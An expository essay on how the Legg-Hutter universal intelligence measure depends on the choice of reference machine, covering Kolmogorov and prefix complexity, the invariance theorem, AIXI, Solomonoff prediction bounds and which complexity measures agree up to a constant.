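# Complexity measures in definitions of intelligence: when the score is subjective, and when different measures agree up to a constant

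## How intelligence is scored with a complexity measure

Universal intelligence is a numerical measure of how well an agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person, performs across every environment that a computer could simulate. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in the mid-2000s. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) summarized a range of expert definitions in the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that statement into an equation. The equation adds up the agent's success in all the environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Legg and Hutter measure an environment's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. That length depends on the computer, so somebody has to choose one, and the choice can change which of two agents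 scores higher. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether this makes the score subjective.

The measure is still used as a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses it as the basis for a formal upper limit on machine intelligence, but acknowledges a large gap between the theory and present-day systems.

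### Agents, environments and rewards

The set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action from a finite list, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. The score depends only on behaviour, so the theory treats the agent and its policy, written π, as the same thing. An algorithm and a lookup table that always act alike get the same score. An environment, written μ, is a computable process that fixes the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history.

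Animal trainers use treats to teach a dog a task because they can't explain it in words, and Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason. The goal is therefore part of the environment. A chess environment, for example, rewards the agent for winning at chess.

One example is a guessing game. Each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, always guessing 1 wins half the rounds, and always guessing 0 wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and switch guesses.

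The value V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. In an endless game, which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. After 1,000 rounds they are 900 and 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time horizon by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so every value lies between 0 and 1. If the coin game pays 2^-k for a correct guess in round k, always guessing one head has a value of 1/2 and always guessing none has a value of 1/4. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, get the same range by discounting, which shrinks later rewards on a fixed schedule.

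The score covers all computable environments that meet this condition. Without the restriction to computable environments, it would also cover processes that have no finite description and that no test could run. Computable environments can still be random. For example, a program can give the exact odds of a fair coin toss even though it cannot predict the result.

### Program length as a measure of complexity

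In this theory, a program is a string of 0s and 1s that a machine takes as input. A universal machine, written U or V, can run any other computer's programs, given a suitable translation. A laptop with unlimited memory would qualify. The plain complexity C(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the chosen machine.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n-10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short.

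Giving each string x the weight 2^-C(x) turns complexity into weights that halve with every extra bit, but if C is plain complexity, the weights add up to infinity. Any string of n bits has a program of at most n + c bits, where c is the length in bits of the instruction "print what follows". The 2^n strings of length n therefore have a combined weight of at least 2^n × 2^-(n+c), which is 2^-c. This lower bound is the same for every length, and there are infinitely many lengths.

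The remedy is to require that no program be the beginning of another. Telephone numbers follow the same rule, so an exchange can connect a call without waiting for more digits. The prefix complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x under this rule. The weights 2^-K(x) then sum to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality.

The proof uses a fair coin tossed forever, with the results written as 0s and 1s. The chance that the sequence starts with a particular n-bit program is 2^-n. No program is the beginning of another, so the sequence can start with at most one program. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their chances add up to at most 1. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. Different objects have different shortest programs, so the weights 2^-K(x) also add up to at most 1.

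Prefix complexity, K, is defined for strings, so Legg and Hutter number the computable environments and take the prefix complexity of each environment's number. The universal machine on which they count the bits is called the reference machine. No program can compute K for every input, so the score is a definition that practical tests can only approximate.

### The formula and the case for simplicity weights

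With these pieces in place, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments. V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in one environment, and 2^-K(μ) is how much that environment counts. An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits counts for 1/1024, and one with 11 bits for half of that. Since the weights sum to at most 1 and the values lie between 0 and 1, so does the score.

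Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess machine, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after each observation. The learner picks the best entry nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It should score higher than Deep Blue because it gains a little reward in many simple environments. Legg and Hutter argue for this ordering informally, without calculating the scores.

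Some of their reasons for weighting by simplicity are stronger than others. One is that equal weights are impossible over an infinite list of environments, because any fixed positive number added infinitely often gives infinity. For the sum to be finite, the weights must shrink towards zero, whatever the order of the list. Any workable scheme therefore favours some environments heavily, but the arithmetic does not determine which ones.

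Legg and Hutter turn to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. An agent in an unknown environment has to guess what that environment is like. Intelligence tests pose the same problem when they ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. Legg and Hutter infer that using the razor is part of what people mean by intelligence, and that a measure should reward it on average, even though it sometimes leads to disaster. In one of their stories, a man points to twenty ten-dollar notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?". Saying yes wins the note each time, except at the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hasn't spotted the pattern may say no to that note and survive, but only by luck.

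An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions over many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. The first objection does not apply to K, which is exact once someone has fixed the machine, but the second does, because nothing in the definition of K shows that worlds with short programs are common. Genewein and colleagues answer that the simplicity prior is "not an arbitrary choice", since algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. That may justify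 the general shape of the weights, but it does not determine which machine to use.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that performance on environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments have a complexity above 100. Changing the machine that runs the programs can change which environments have programs this short.

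### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

A universal prior is any weighting that gives every environment in the class a positive weight, with the weights summing to at most 1. The weights 2^-K(μ) are one example, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes as a natural choice among several.

With a universal prior, the score Υ(π) is also the agent's expected reward in a lottery over environments. The lottery draws each environment with probability equal to its weight, and the agent is placed in it without knowing which one it is. If the weights sum to less than 1, the leftover probability gives zero reward. Legg and Hutter (2006) also write the score this way in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter version of the proposal, as the value of the policy in a single mixture of environments.

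AIXI is the policy with the highest score. This is because Hutter and Legg derived the score from the same theory as AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000. AIXI starts with the universal prior as its belief about which environment it is in. After each observation it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which lowers the weight of environments that predicted the observation poorly. It then considers the possible futures after each available action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase that reward. A specialist may well beat AIXI in a particular environment, but no policy has a higher weighted average across all environments. AIXI is uncomputable because K is.

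AIXI gets the highest score only when it and the score use the same reference machine, as Leike and Hutter stress. More recent definitions make this dependence explicit. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) leaves the prior unspecified in its definition and calls AIXI optimal with respect to whichever prior is chosen.

### Where the choice of machine enters

Suppose two agents earn the same in every environment except A and B. Agent 1 earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and agent 2 earns 0 in A and 1 in B. On machine U, the complexity of A is 2 bits and that of B is 4 bits. On machine V, A is 4 bits and B is 2 bits.

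| Reference machine | Weight of A | Weight of B | Score of agent 1 | Score of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2^-2 = 0.25 | 2^-4 = 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| V | 2^-4 = 0.0625 | 2^-2 = 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

Agent 1 is four times as intelligent as agent 2 on U but a quarter as intelligent on V, although neither agent has changed.

A pair of machines like this is easy to build. Suppose that on U the program 01 produces A and the program 1101 produces B, and that A has no other program shorter than four bits. Let V be identical to U except that it swaps the effects of these two programs. V can still produce everything that U can, and no program on V is the beginning of another. The invariance theorem limits how far complexities on two such machines can differ. Here they differ by at most two bits, which is enough to reverse the order of A and B.

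The reversal requires agents that are good at different things. A third agent that earns 0.9 in both environments scores about 0.281 on both U and V, beating the other two agents on each. But it would not lead on every machine. If A took 2 bits and B took 6, agent 1 would score 0.25 and the third agent 0.239.

In 2006, Legg and Hutter remarked that K depends on the machine only up to an additive constant, so they fixed one universal machine. In both of their papers, they call the measure objective but concede that a different reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents.

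### Three meanings of "subjective"

These statements look inconsistent, but much depends on what "subjective" means, and the literature uses it in at least three ways.

A score may be *relative to a convention*. In the decathlon, a points table converts times and distances into a total, and a different table could produce a different winner. The result is still not a matter of opinion, because everyone who applies the agreed table gets the same total. The Legg-Hutter score is clearly relative in this way, even though it needs no judges. When Legg and Hutter called it objective in 2006, they were contrasting it with the Turing test, in which a panel of judges has to decide whether a machine passes.

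A score may also *depend on a prior belief*. If 2^-K(μ) stands for the probability that an agent will face environment μ, then choosing a machine means taking a view on what the world is probably like. Two people with different views will rank agents differently, and neither has to be mistaken. Dominitz and Manski's objection is of this kind, because they doubt the belief behind the weights.

Finally, a score may be *open to any answer*, meaning that for any agent, some choice of machine ranks it highest. This is a much stronger claim, and the two-environment example does not prove it. Leike and Hutter mean something close to this when they call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". Hutter co-wrote both that paper and the one that calls the measure objective. The two claims are compatible as long as "objective" means only that the score does not depend on judges.

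The debate over which reference machine to use has produced four positions. The first is that the choice hardly matters, because simple and natural machines should all give sensible results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tried to turn the definition into a practical test, took this as its working assumption. Leike and Hutter defend the opposite position, that the choice is decisive, because a badly chosen machine can put almost any policy near the top. Others hold that some machine is privileged, for instance by being the simplest in a precise sense, and that finding it would make the score unique. The last position is that the definition itself should change. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proposes a different definition, partly because the Legg-Hutter score depends on a reference machine.

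## The case that the choice of machine hardly matters

The idea behind this position is familiar from programming languages. A computer that only runs C can run a Python program with the help of an interpreter, a program that reads Python code and carries it out. The interpreter has the same length whatever the Python program does. So a string with a short description in Python also has a fairly short one in C, namely the interpreter followed by the Python description. The invariance theorem extends this to all universal machines.

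### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that the complexities K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c bits for every string x.

In the proof, a machine U is universal if every other machine has a translation prefix, a fixed string of bits that can be put before any of that machine's programs to make U give the same output. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote a textbook construction of such a machine, which starts from a numbered list of all machines. The universal machine counts the zeros before the first 1 in its input, finds the matching machine on the list and imitates it on the remaining bits. For example, the translation prefix for the fifth machine is 00001. For prefix complexity, the list contains only machines on which no program is the beginning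 of another.

Now take any string x, and let p be its shortest program on V, so that p has K_V(x) bits. Let v be the prefix that makes U behave like V, and |v| its length. If U reads v followed by p, it outputs x. That input has K_V(x) + |v| bits. The shortest program for x on U may be shorter than this, but it can't be longer, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|

V is universal too, so some prefix u makes it behave like U, and the same steps give K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |u|. The translation constant c is the larger of |u| and |v|. Neither prefix depends on x, so the same c works for every string.

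If c is 500, a string with a complexity of 1,000,000 bits on U has a complexity between 999,500 and 1,000,500 bits on V, a change of at most 0.05%. For a string with a complexity of 100 bits on U, the theorem guarantees only that its complexity on V is at most 600 bits. The possible change is therefore proportionally small only for complex objects.

Ray Solomonoff published essentially this result in a 1964 paper on inductive inference, where he called the prefix the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other. In 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov introduced the same measure of complexity and observed that some machines are optimal, meaning their complexity values exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. The proof above shows that every machine universal in Solomonoff's sense is also optimal in Kolmogorov's. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one optimal machine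 without being arbitrary. But as Bauwens and colleagues report, he expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is little compared with the complexity of *War and Peace*.

Researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that grew out of this work, mostly leave the machine unspecified. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says they treat the choice as largely insignificant because the field's theorems hold for every universal machine. For example, the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the sum of their separate complexities, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of their length. Changing the machine changes each complexity by a bounded amount, which the logarithmic term absorbs. On this view, anything that varies with the machine is an artefact, and a sound theory makes no claims about it.

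### Why prediction survives a change of machine

The theorem is most useful in sequence prediction. A source produces 0s and 1s one at a time, and a predictor guesses each bit before it appears. Solomonoff's predictor gives each computable hypothesis about the source a starting weight of 2^-K and updates the weights as the bits arrive, just as AIXI does with environments. In the simplest version, the predictor takes the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities for the next bit and guesses the more likely bit.

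Suppose the source follows a fixed computable rule with complexity K. The correct hypothesis has a weight of 2^-K and gives the actual sequence a probability of 1, so the weighted average gives any opening stretch of the sequence, however long, a probability of at least 2^-K. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit just before seeing it. Whenever the predictor guessed wrong, it had given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so after m errors the product is at most 2^-m. Since the product is also at least 2^-K, m cannot exceed K.

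If the rule has a complexity of 100 bits, the predictor makes at most 100 errors, even if the sequence goes on forever. If switching to another machine adds a translation constant of 20 bits, it makes at most 120. Because changing the machine raises the limit only by a constant, even Leike and Hutter accept that prediction works with any universal machine.

Changing the machine moves the guaranteed limit on errors by at most c, but the actual number of errors can change by more. One machine's predictor might make 3 errors on a sequence for which the guarantee allows 100, while another's makes 90. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes the limit as tight in a sense, so the extra errors are a real possibility. The machines agree more closely if the predictor is scored by its surprise at each bit, which is −log2 of the probability it gave to that bit. The two machines'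 averages never differ by more than a factor of 2^c on any stretch of any sequence, so the total surprise never differs by more than c bits.

Random sources are harder, because even a predictor that uses the true probabilities keeps making errors. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares this ideal predictor with Solomonoff's. Both guess at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign. If the ideal predictor makes E errors on average, Solomonoff's makes on average fewer than H + √(2EH) more, where H is about 0.69 times the complexity of the source, plus a constant. For a source that follows a fixed rule, E is zero and the limit is H.

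If a source has a complexity of 100 bits and the ideal predictor's errors, E, reach 1,000,000, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 11,800 more errors, ignoring the constant. If a change of machine raises the complexity to 120 bits, this limit rises to about 13,000. The difference of more than a thousand errors keeps growing with E. But the limit has only risen from 1.2% to 1.3% of E, and both percentages shrink towards zero as E grows.

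Under Bayes' rule, enough data can outweigh the effect of changing machines. Suppose that moving from machine U to machine V makes the hypothesis "this coin always lands heads" 20 bits more complex and leaves the hypothesis "this coin is fair" unchanged. The odds of the first hypothesis against the second fall by a factor of 2^20, about a million. Each head doubles those odds, because it has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so twenty more heads make up the difference. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) concludes from this kind of reasoning that the choice of machine does not seem too crucial when there is enough data. It treats the remaining dependence as useful, since a designer can reduce the training data required by choosing a machine that builds in prior knowledge.

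This argument depends on having enough data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also argues that the prior matters less as observations accumulate, but warns that it can have a significant effect in short-term applications. In an extreme case given by Leike and Hutter, a machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and nothing guarantees that its predictor will make fewer than m errors, even on a string of zeros. The constant is finite, but a short task may end before the predictor has seen enough data to overcome it.

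### What the theorem gives for intelligence scores

The same constant limits how far a Legg-Hutter score can move. If K_V(μ) is at most K_U(μ) + c, then the weight of environment μ on V is at least 2^-c times its weight on U. The inequality in the other direction shows that the weight on V is at most 2^c times the weight on U. The agent's value in μ does not depend on the machine and is never negative. Multiplying each weight by that value and adding up the results gives

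2^-c Υ_U(π) ≤ Υ_V(π) ≤ 2^c Υ_U(π)

The earlier example with environments A and B reaches this limit. With c equal to 2, one agent's score fell by a factor of 2^2 and the other's rose by the same factor, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that their order stays the same.

A large constant doesn't necessarily change the ranking, though. Suppose V is a copy of U with the added rule that every program must begin with a million extra zeros. Every complexity rises by exactly a million bits, and every score shrinks by a factor of 2^1,000,000, so the ranking of agents and the ratio between any two scores stay the same. The ranking can change only if the new machine makes some environments simpler relative to others.

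The analogy with prediction is also incomplete, because a predictor's data gradually correct its starting weights, while the formula for Υ applies the weights once, to values that already cover the agent's whole life. The agent may learn during that life, but its experience does not change how much each environment counts. A defender of the score therefore has to argue that a capable agent will do well under any reasonable set of weights.

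### Legg and Hutter's defence

Legg and Hutter made roughly this argument in 2007. They wrote that the limit on how far the weights can change "affords us some protection", though not enough to keep the ranking of agents the same. They suggested limiting the size of the reference machine, for example by its state-symbol complexity, which depends on how many internal states the machine has and how many symbols it can write. They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would then have only a minor effect on highly intelligent agents that can handle many environments.

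They do not explain why a small machine would help, but the proof of the invariance theorem suggests a reason. Suppose an environment's shortest program is 1,000 bits on U and 5 bits on V. Since K_U is at most K_V + |v|, the prefix v must have at least 995 bits. V's rules must therefore contain most of the environment's description, and a machine with few states and symbols is too small to hold that much. So the proposal excludes the crudest ways of rigging the score, but it does not select a single machine, and someone still has to decide how to measure a machine's size.

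The expectation about highly intelligent agents is harder to support. One way to make it precise is to measure how far an agent falls short of the best value any policy could achieve in each environment, then sum these shortfalls with the weights used in Υ. No shortfall is negative, so changing the machine multiplies the total by at most 2^c. If c were 20, an agent with a total shortfall of 2^-30 on U would have a total shortfall of at most 2^-10, or about 0.001, on V, so it would still be close to perfect.

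But no agent can get that close, because some environments reward opposite actions. One might give full reward if the agent's first action is "up" and nothing otherwise, while another does the same for "down". An agent that chooses "up" gets nothing in the second, and one that tosses a coin loses half the reward in each. If both environments have a complexity of 10 bits, every agent has a total shortfall of at least 2^-10. For c = 20 the limit on V is then at least 2^10, which does not constrain a score between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore does not justify Legg and Hutter's expectation, even for AIXI. That expectation remains a conjecture about simple machines, on which opposite environments like these might well have similar weights.

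Separately, they rank simple agents by ability. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, followed by the table-keeping learner that beats Deep Blue. That learner cannot account for its own previous action, so it fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time. An agent that keeps statistics on the last two rounds learns to alternate, so it ranks higher.

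That agent still looks only one reward ahead, so it does poorly on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward in every round. Climbing brings nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and earns 16 times that round's reward for resting. All rewards halve each round, so climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting twice. The two-round agent rests except when it occasionally acts at random. The best of the simple agents climbs because it adds up its estimates for the next two rewards.

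Legg and Hutter report that the order of these agents was "not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine". They give no calculations, but one might expect this from their reasoning. Each agent can exploit every regularity that the one below it can, and some others. If it also did at least as well in every environment, it would score at least as high on every machine, since all the weights are positive.

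But Legg and Hutter say only that the table-keeping learner beats the random agent in almost all environments. The random agent can outscore an agent that forms habits if the environment permanently stops giving reward once an action has been repeated ten times in a row. On a machine where such an environment has a one-bit program, the random agent could score higher overall than the learner. The word "natural" has to exclude such machines, but Legg and Hutter do not define it. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called formally identifying natural machines the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest.

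The two papers also differ on simple agents. In 2006, Legg and Hutter warned that a change of machine "could be significant" for agents less complex than the reference machine. The 2007 paper replaces that warning with the reassuring remark about the order of the simple agents. Both can be true, because agents' scores can change a lot without changing their order, but the 2007 paper doesn't explain why the warning was dropped.

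A test depends less on the choice of machine if each question has one explanation that is much simpler than its rivals. Legg and Hutter point to the C-Test, a set of sequence puzzles by José Hernández-Orallo in which this is always the case. For "a, d, g, j", the answer is m. Changing the machine can shift the complexity of each explanation by at most c, so it can narrow the gap between two explanations by at most 2c. If the gap is wider than that, the simplest explanation is the same on both machines. The answer to each question then stays the same, but the weights that a general score gives the questions may still change.

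### What "objective" can mean here

Legg and Hutter also write in the 2007 paper that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". As in 2006, they mean that the score needs no human judges. They discuss the reference machine separately, under the heading "Unbiased", so the claim is compatible with a score that depends on a convention.

The claim is weaker if "subjective" means depending on a prior belief. Legg and Hutter argue that computation is a fundamental concept rather than the product of a particular culture, since all the models of computation proposed so far have turned out to be equally powerful. This is a good reason to use the computable environments as the class to test, because every universal machine can produce all of them. It does not support any particular set of weights, because the weights depend on program length, and equally powerful machines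 can need programs of very different lengths to compute the same things.

The invariance theorem also does not answer the objection that, for any given agent, there is some machine that favours it. For any two fixed machines, the factor 2^c limits how much their scores can disagree. But the theorem sets no upper limit on c across all pairs of machines, so a critic who can choose the second machine can make the permitted disagreement as large as he likes.

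## Which complexity measures agree up to a constant

The invariance theorem applies to universal machines of the same kind. It does not cover some other ways of measuring complexity, such as adding a penalty for running time or counting all the programs for an object instead of only the shortest. Two measures are equivalent up to a constant if they differ by at most some fixed c for all objects. Replacing K with an equivalent measure multiplies every weight in the Legg-Hutter score by a factor between 2^-c and 2^c, so the limits from the previous section still hold. If the new measure is not equivalent, no fixed c bounds the factor in this way for all environments.

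### Optimal machines

Two complexity measures differ by at most a constant if they come from machines that are optimal in the same class, such as the class of all computable machines or the class of prefix-free machines, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. Gács (2021) states the result in this form in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*. Conversely, any machine in the same class whose complexities stay within a constant of an optimal machine's is also optimal.

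Optimality is weaker than Solomonoff's universality, which requires a translation prefix for every other machine. Bauwens and colleagues show this with a machine that accepts only programs of even length. Its programs are U's programs with 1 added in front of the odd-length ones and 01 in front of the even-length ones. This adds at most two bits, so the machine is optimal. It isn't universal, because it can't use a prefix to imitate a machine that gives an output for every input, such as one that prints its input back. To do so with a prefix v, it would have to accept v followed by any string, including strings that make the total length odd.

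The difference does not change the values of plain complexity. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine D there is a universal machine with exactly the same complexity function. Their proof uses programs of D that don't affect its complexity function. A program that begins with d zeros has a shorter description, which gives d in about 2 log d bits (base 2) and then the rest of the program. For d = 100, this replaces 100 bits with about 14, plus a constant. A description of the program also describes its output, so when d is large enough, no program beginning with d zeros is the shortest for its output.

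Bauwens and colleagues can therefore change what D does with those programs without lengthening any string's shortest program. They make D run z on a universal machine when its input is d zeros followed by z. The new machine is universal, because it can imitate any other machine when given d zeros followed by the universal machine's translation prefix for that machine. The change doesn't lower any string's complexity either, provided d is larger than the constant by which D's complexities can exceed the universal machine's.

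The same result holds for prefix complexity. A definition of intelligence that uses only the complexity values can therefore require either property. Requiring universality does not narrow the choice of complexity functions.

### Why being able to compute everything is not enough

Gács warns that not every function capable of simulating all others yields an optimal machine. For example, let U be a universal machine, and let D be a machine that accepts a program only if every bit is written twice. D removes the duplicates and runs the result on U, so the program 0110 on U becomes 00111100 on D. D can output everything that U can, but C_D(x) = 2C_U(x) for every x. The two measures therefore differ by C_U(x), which has no upper limit.

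U's programs are easy to translate for D, but the translation doubles their length, whereas a translation prefix adds the same number of bits to every program.

Doubling every complexity squares every weight, which shifts the score towards the simplest environments and can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent 1 earns full reward in one environment with a complexity of 10 bits, agent 2 earns full reward in 100 environments with a complexity of 15 bits each, and neither earns anything elsewhere. On U, agent 1 scores 2^-10, or about 0.001, and agent 2 scores 100 × 2^-15, or about 0.003. On D, the scores are 2^-20 and 100 × 2^-30, so agent 1 leads by a factor of about ten.

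A milder version of the problem arises with ordinary text files. Suppose a programming language accepts only the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, and the file stores each character in eight bits. Each character can carry at most about 6.6 bits of information, so a program that prints a random string of a million bits takes up about 1.2 million bits. The excess grows in proportion to the string's length. Gács avoids this by counting each symbol from an alphabet of r symbols as log r bits.

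*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) gives a test that does not mention machines. Any measure that meets the three conditions in the table differs from plain complexity by at most a constant. Each condition is needed, because some measure meets the other two and differs from plain complexity by more than a constant.

| Condition | Requirement | A measure that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
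| Processing | Applying a computable function raises complexity by at most a constant, which may depend on the function | The length of the string |
| Approximation | A program can list falling estimates that eventually reach the true value | Plain complexity with a halting oracle |
| Counting | The number of strings with complexity below n lies between two fixed multiples of 2^n | Complexity on the doubled-bit machine |

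Length fails the processing condition because a computable function can turn a 20-bit number into a string of up to a million zeros. The doubled-bit machine fails the counting condition because only about 2^(n/2) strings have complexity below n on it.

The counting condition also solves one of Shen's exercises by showing that the complexities on an optimal machine cannot all be powers of 2. If they were, the number of strings with complexity below n would be the same for n = 1,025 and n = 2,048. Rounding complexities up to the next even number is harmless because it adds at most one bit, but rounding up to the next power of 2 can nearly double them.

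### Machines with a halting oracle

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. No computer can do this for every program. A machine with access to the oracle can ignore it, so the oracle never raises complexity by more than a constant, but there is no fixed limit on how much it can lower complexity.

The standard example is Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a universal prefix-free machine stops if fair coin tosses supply the bits of its program. Bauwens and colleagues note that the binary digits of Ω are random in a technical sense, which implies that the first n of them have a prefix complexity of at least n minus a constant. They also note that a computer can approximate Ω from below by running all programs in parallel and adding up the probabilities of those that have stopped so far.

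With a halting oracle, we can compute the digits of Ω from the approximation. To find out whether Ω is greater than 1/2, we write a program that runs the approximation and stops once the total exceeds 1/2, then ask the oracle whether this program ever stops. The answer gives the first digit. Asking the same question about 1/4 or 3/4 gives the second, and so on. A program for the first million digits therefore needs only the number 1,000,000 and a fixed set of instructions, which take at most about 30 bits plus a constant, while the shortest program on an ordinary machine has about a million bits.

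Two optimal machines with the same oracle assign complexities that differ by at most a constant, by the same proof as before. The invariance theorem therefore holds within each class of machines, but it cannot justify choosing one class over another.

### Plain and prefix complexity

Prefix-stable machines, like prefix-free ones, recognise the end of a program. A prefix-stable machine accepts every extension of a valid program and gives the same output, so if 01 is a program for x, then 010 and 011 are too. Bauwens and colleagues show that both kinds of machine produce exactly the same set of complexity functions, namely all whole-number functions K that meet Shen's approximation condition and whose weights 2^-K(x) sum to at most 1.

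The two definitions still agree up to a constant for conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. But in this case it is an open question whether the two sets of functions are exactly the same.

Plain and prefix complexity do not agree up to a constant. Prefix complexity fails Shen's counting condition, because its weights would otherwise add up to infinity, as those of plain complexity do. A program on a prefix-free machine has to include information about where it ends, which takes more bits for long programs. To print a random string of n bits, the program has to give n before the string itself. Gács gives n + 2 log n plus a constant as a simple upper bound on the prefix complexity of an n-bit string. A shorter encoding of n brings the extra length close to log n. For a random string of about a million bits, prefix complexity is typically 20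 to 30 bits higher than plain complexity.

The gap between prefix and plain complexity is smaller for regular strings. Describing a string of n zeros amounts to describing n. Gács gives sharp upper bounds, up to constants, of log n on the plain complexity of n and log n + K(log n) on its prefix complexity. If n is about a million, K(log n) is only a few bits. The gap therefore depends on the string as well as its length.

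The two measures can even differ on which strings of the same length are the most complex. *Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity* (2012) discusses Robert Solovay's 1975 proof that infinitely many strings have the highest possible plain complexity for their length n, up to a constant, but fall short of the highest possible prefix complexity by about log log n. This shortfall grows without limit, but extremely slowly, since log log n is only about 4 for a million-bit string.

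### The shortest program and all the programs together

An object usually has many programs, and K is the length of the shortest. An alternative measure uses all of them, through the universal probability m(x), which is the chance that a prefix-free machine outputs x if coin tosses supply the bits of its program. Each program p that outputs x contributes 2^-|p|, where |p| is its length in bits, so two 17-bit programs contribute as much as one 16-bit program. The measure is −log m(x), which converts the probability to a number of bits.

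The shortest program alone contributes 2^-K(x) to m(x), so −log m(x) is never greater than K(x). By the coding theorem, there is also a constant c such that K(x) ≤ −log m(x) + c for every string x. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* credits Leonid Levin with the theorem and Gregory Chaitin with independent work on it.

*The coding theorem*, a forum post from 2025, gives an elementary proof. An algorithm runs all programs in parallel and keeps an estimate of m(x) for each string x, which rises whenever another program stops with output x. When the estimate first reaches 2^-k for a whole number k, the algorithm gives x a new code word of k + 1 bits. If the estimate passes several of these thresholds at once, the algorithm uses only the largest. Each x receives at most one code word of each length, and the weights of its code words add up to at most m(x), where a code word of n bits has weight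 2^-n. The total for all strings is therefore at most 1, so a version of Kraft's inequality guarantees that the code words can be assigned one at a time with none being a prefix of another.

The last code word that x receives is at most two bits longer than −log m(x). A machine can decode it by rerunning the procedure until the procedure assigns that code word to a string. The reference machine can simulate this decoder with a fixed prefix, so K(x) exceeds −log m(x) by at most the length of the prefix plus two bits. So if a string has high probability because it has many long programs, it must also have a short one.

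The theorem was central to a dispute on the forum LessWrong. Soares (2022), in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, proposed replacing K with −log m, the cross-entropy between the machine's random output and the object. A program that simulates physics has to choose an origin and a set of axes, and specifying them lengthens the program, even though any other choice would work. Soares argued that K includes this extra length, while −log m largely cancels it out, because each possible choice gives another program of about the same length.

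Commenters pointed out that the two measures differ by at most a constant, and Soares added a note accepting this. He still maintained that the constant could matter. If the constant is 10 bits, a large family of long programs can have up to 1,024 times the probability of the shortest program, and he thought the laws of physics looked like such a case.

The ratio between the family's total probability and the shortest program's depends on the machine, though. From any universal prefix-free machine U, we can build a new one that runs the rest of its input on U if the first bit is 0, and decodes the rest with the decoder from the proof if the first bit is 1. The new machine is as universal as U, and on it K exceeds −log m by at most three bits for every string, so the family has at most eight times the probability of the shortest program. Soares is right that K and −log m can rank two hypotheses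 differently. In his example, one 4-bit program predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs predict a 1. K favours the 0, but −log m favours the 1, because the probabilities are 2/32 for the 0 and 3/32 for the 1. Changing the reference machine can reverse rankings in the same way.

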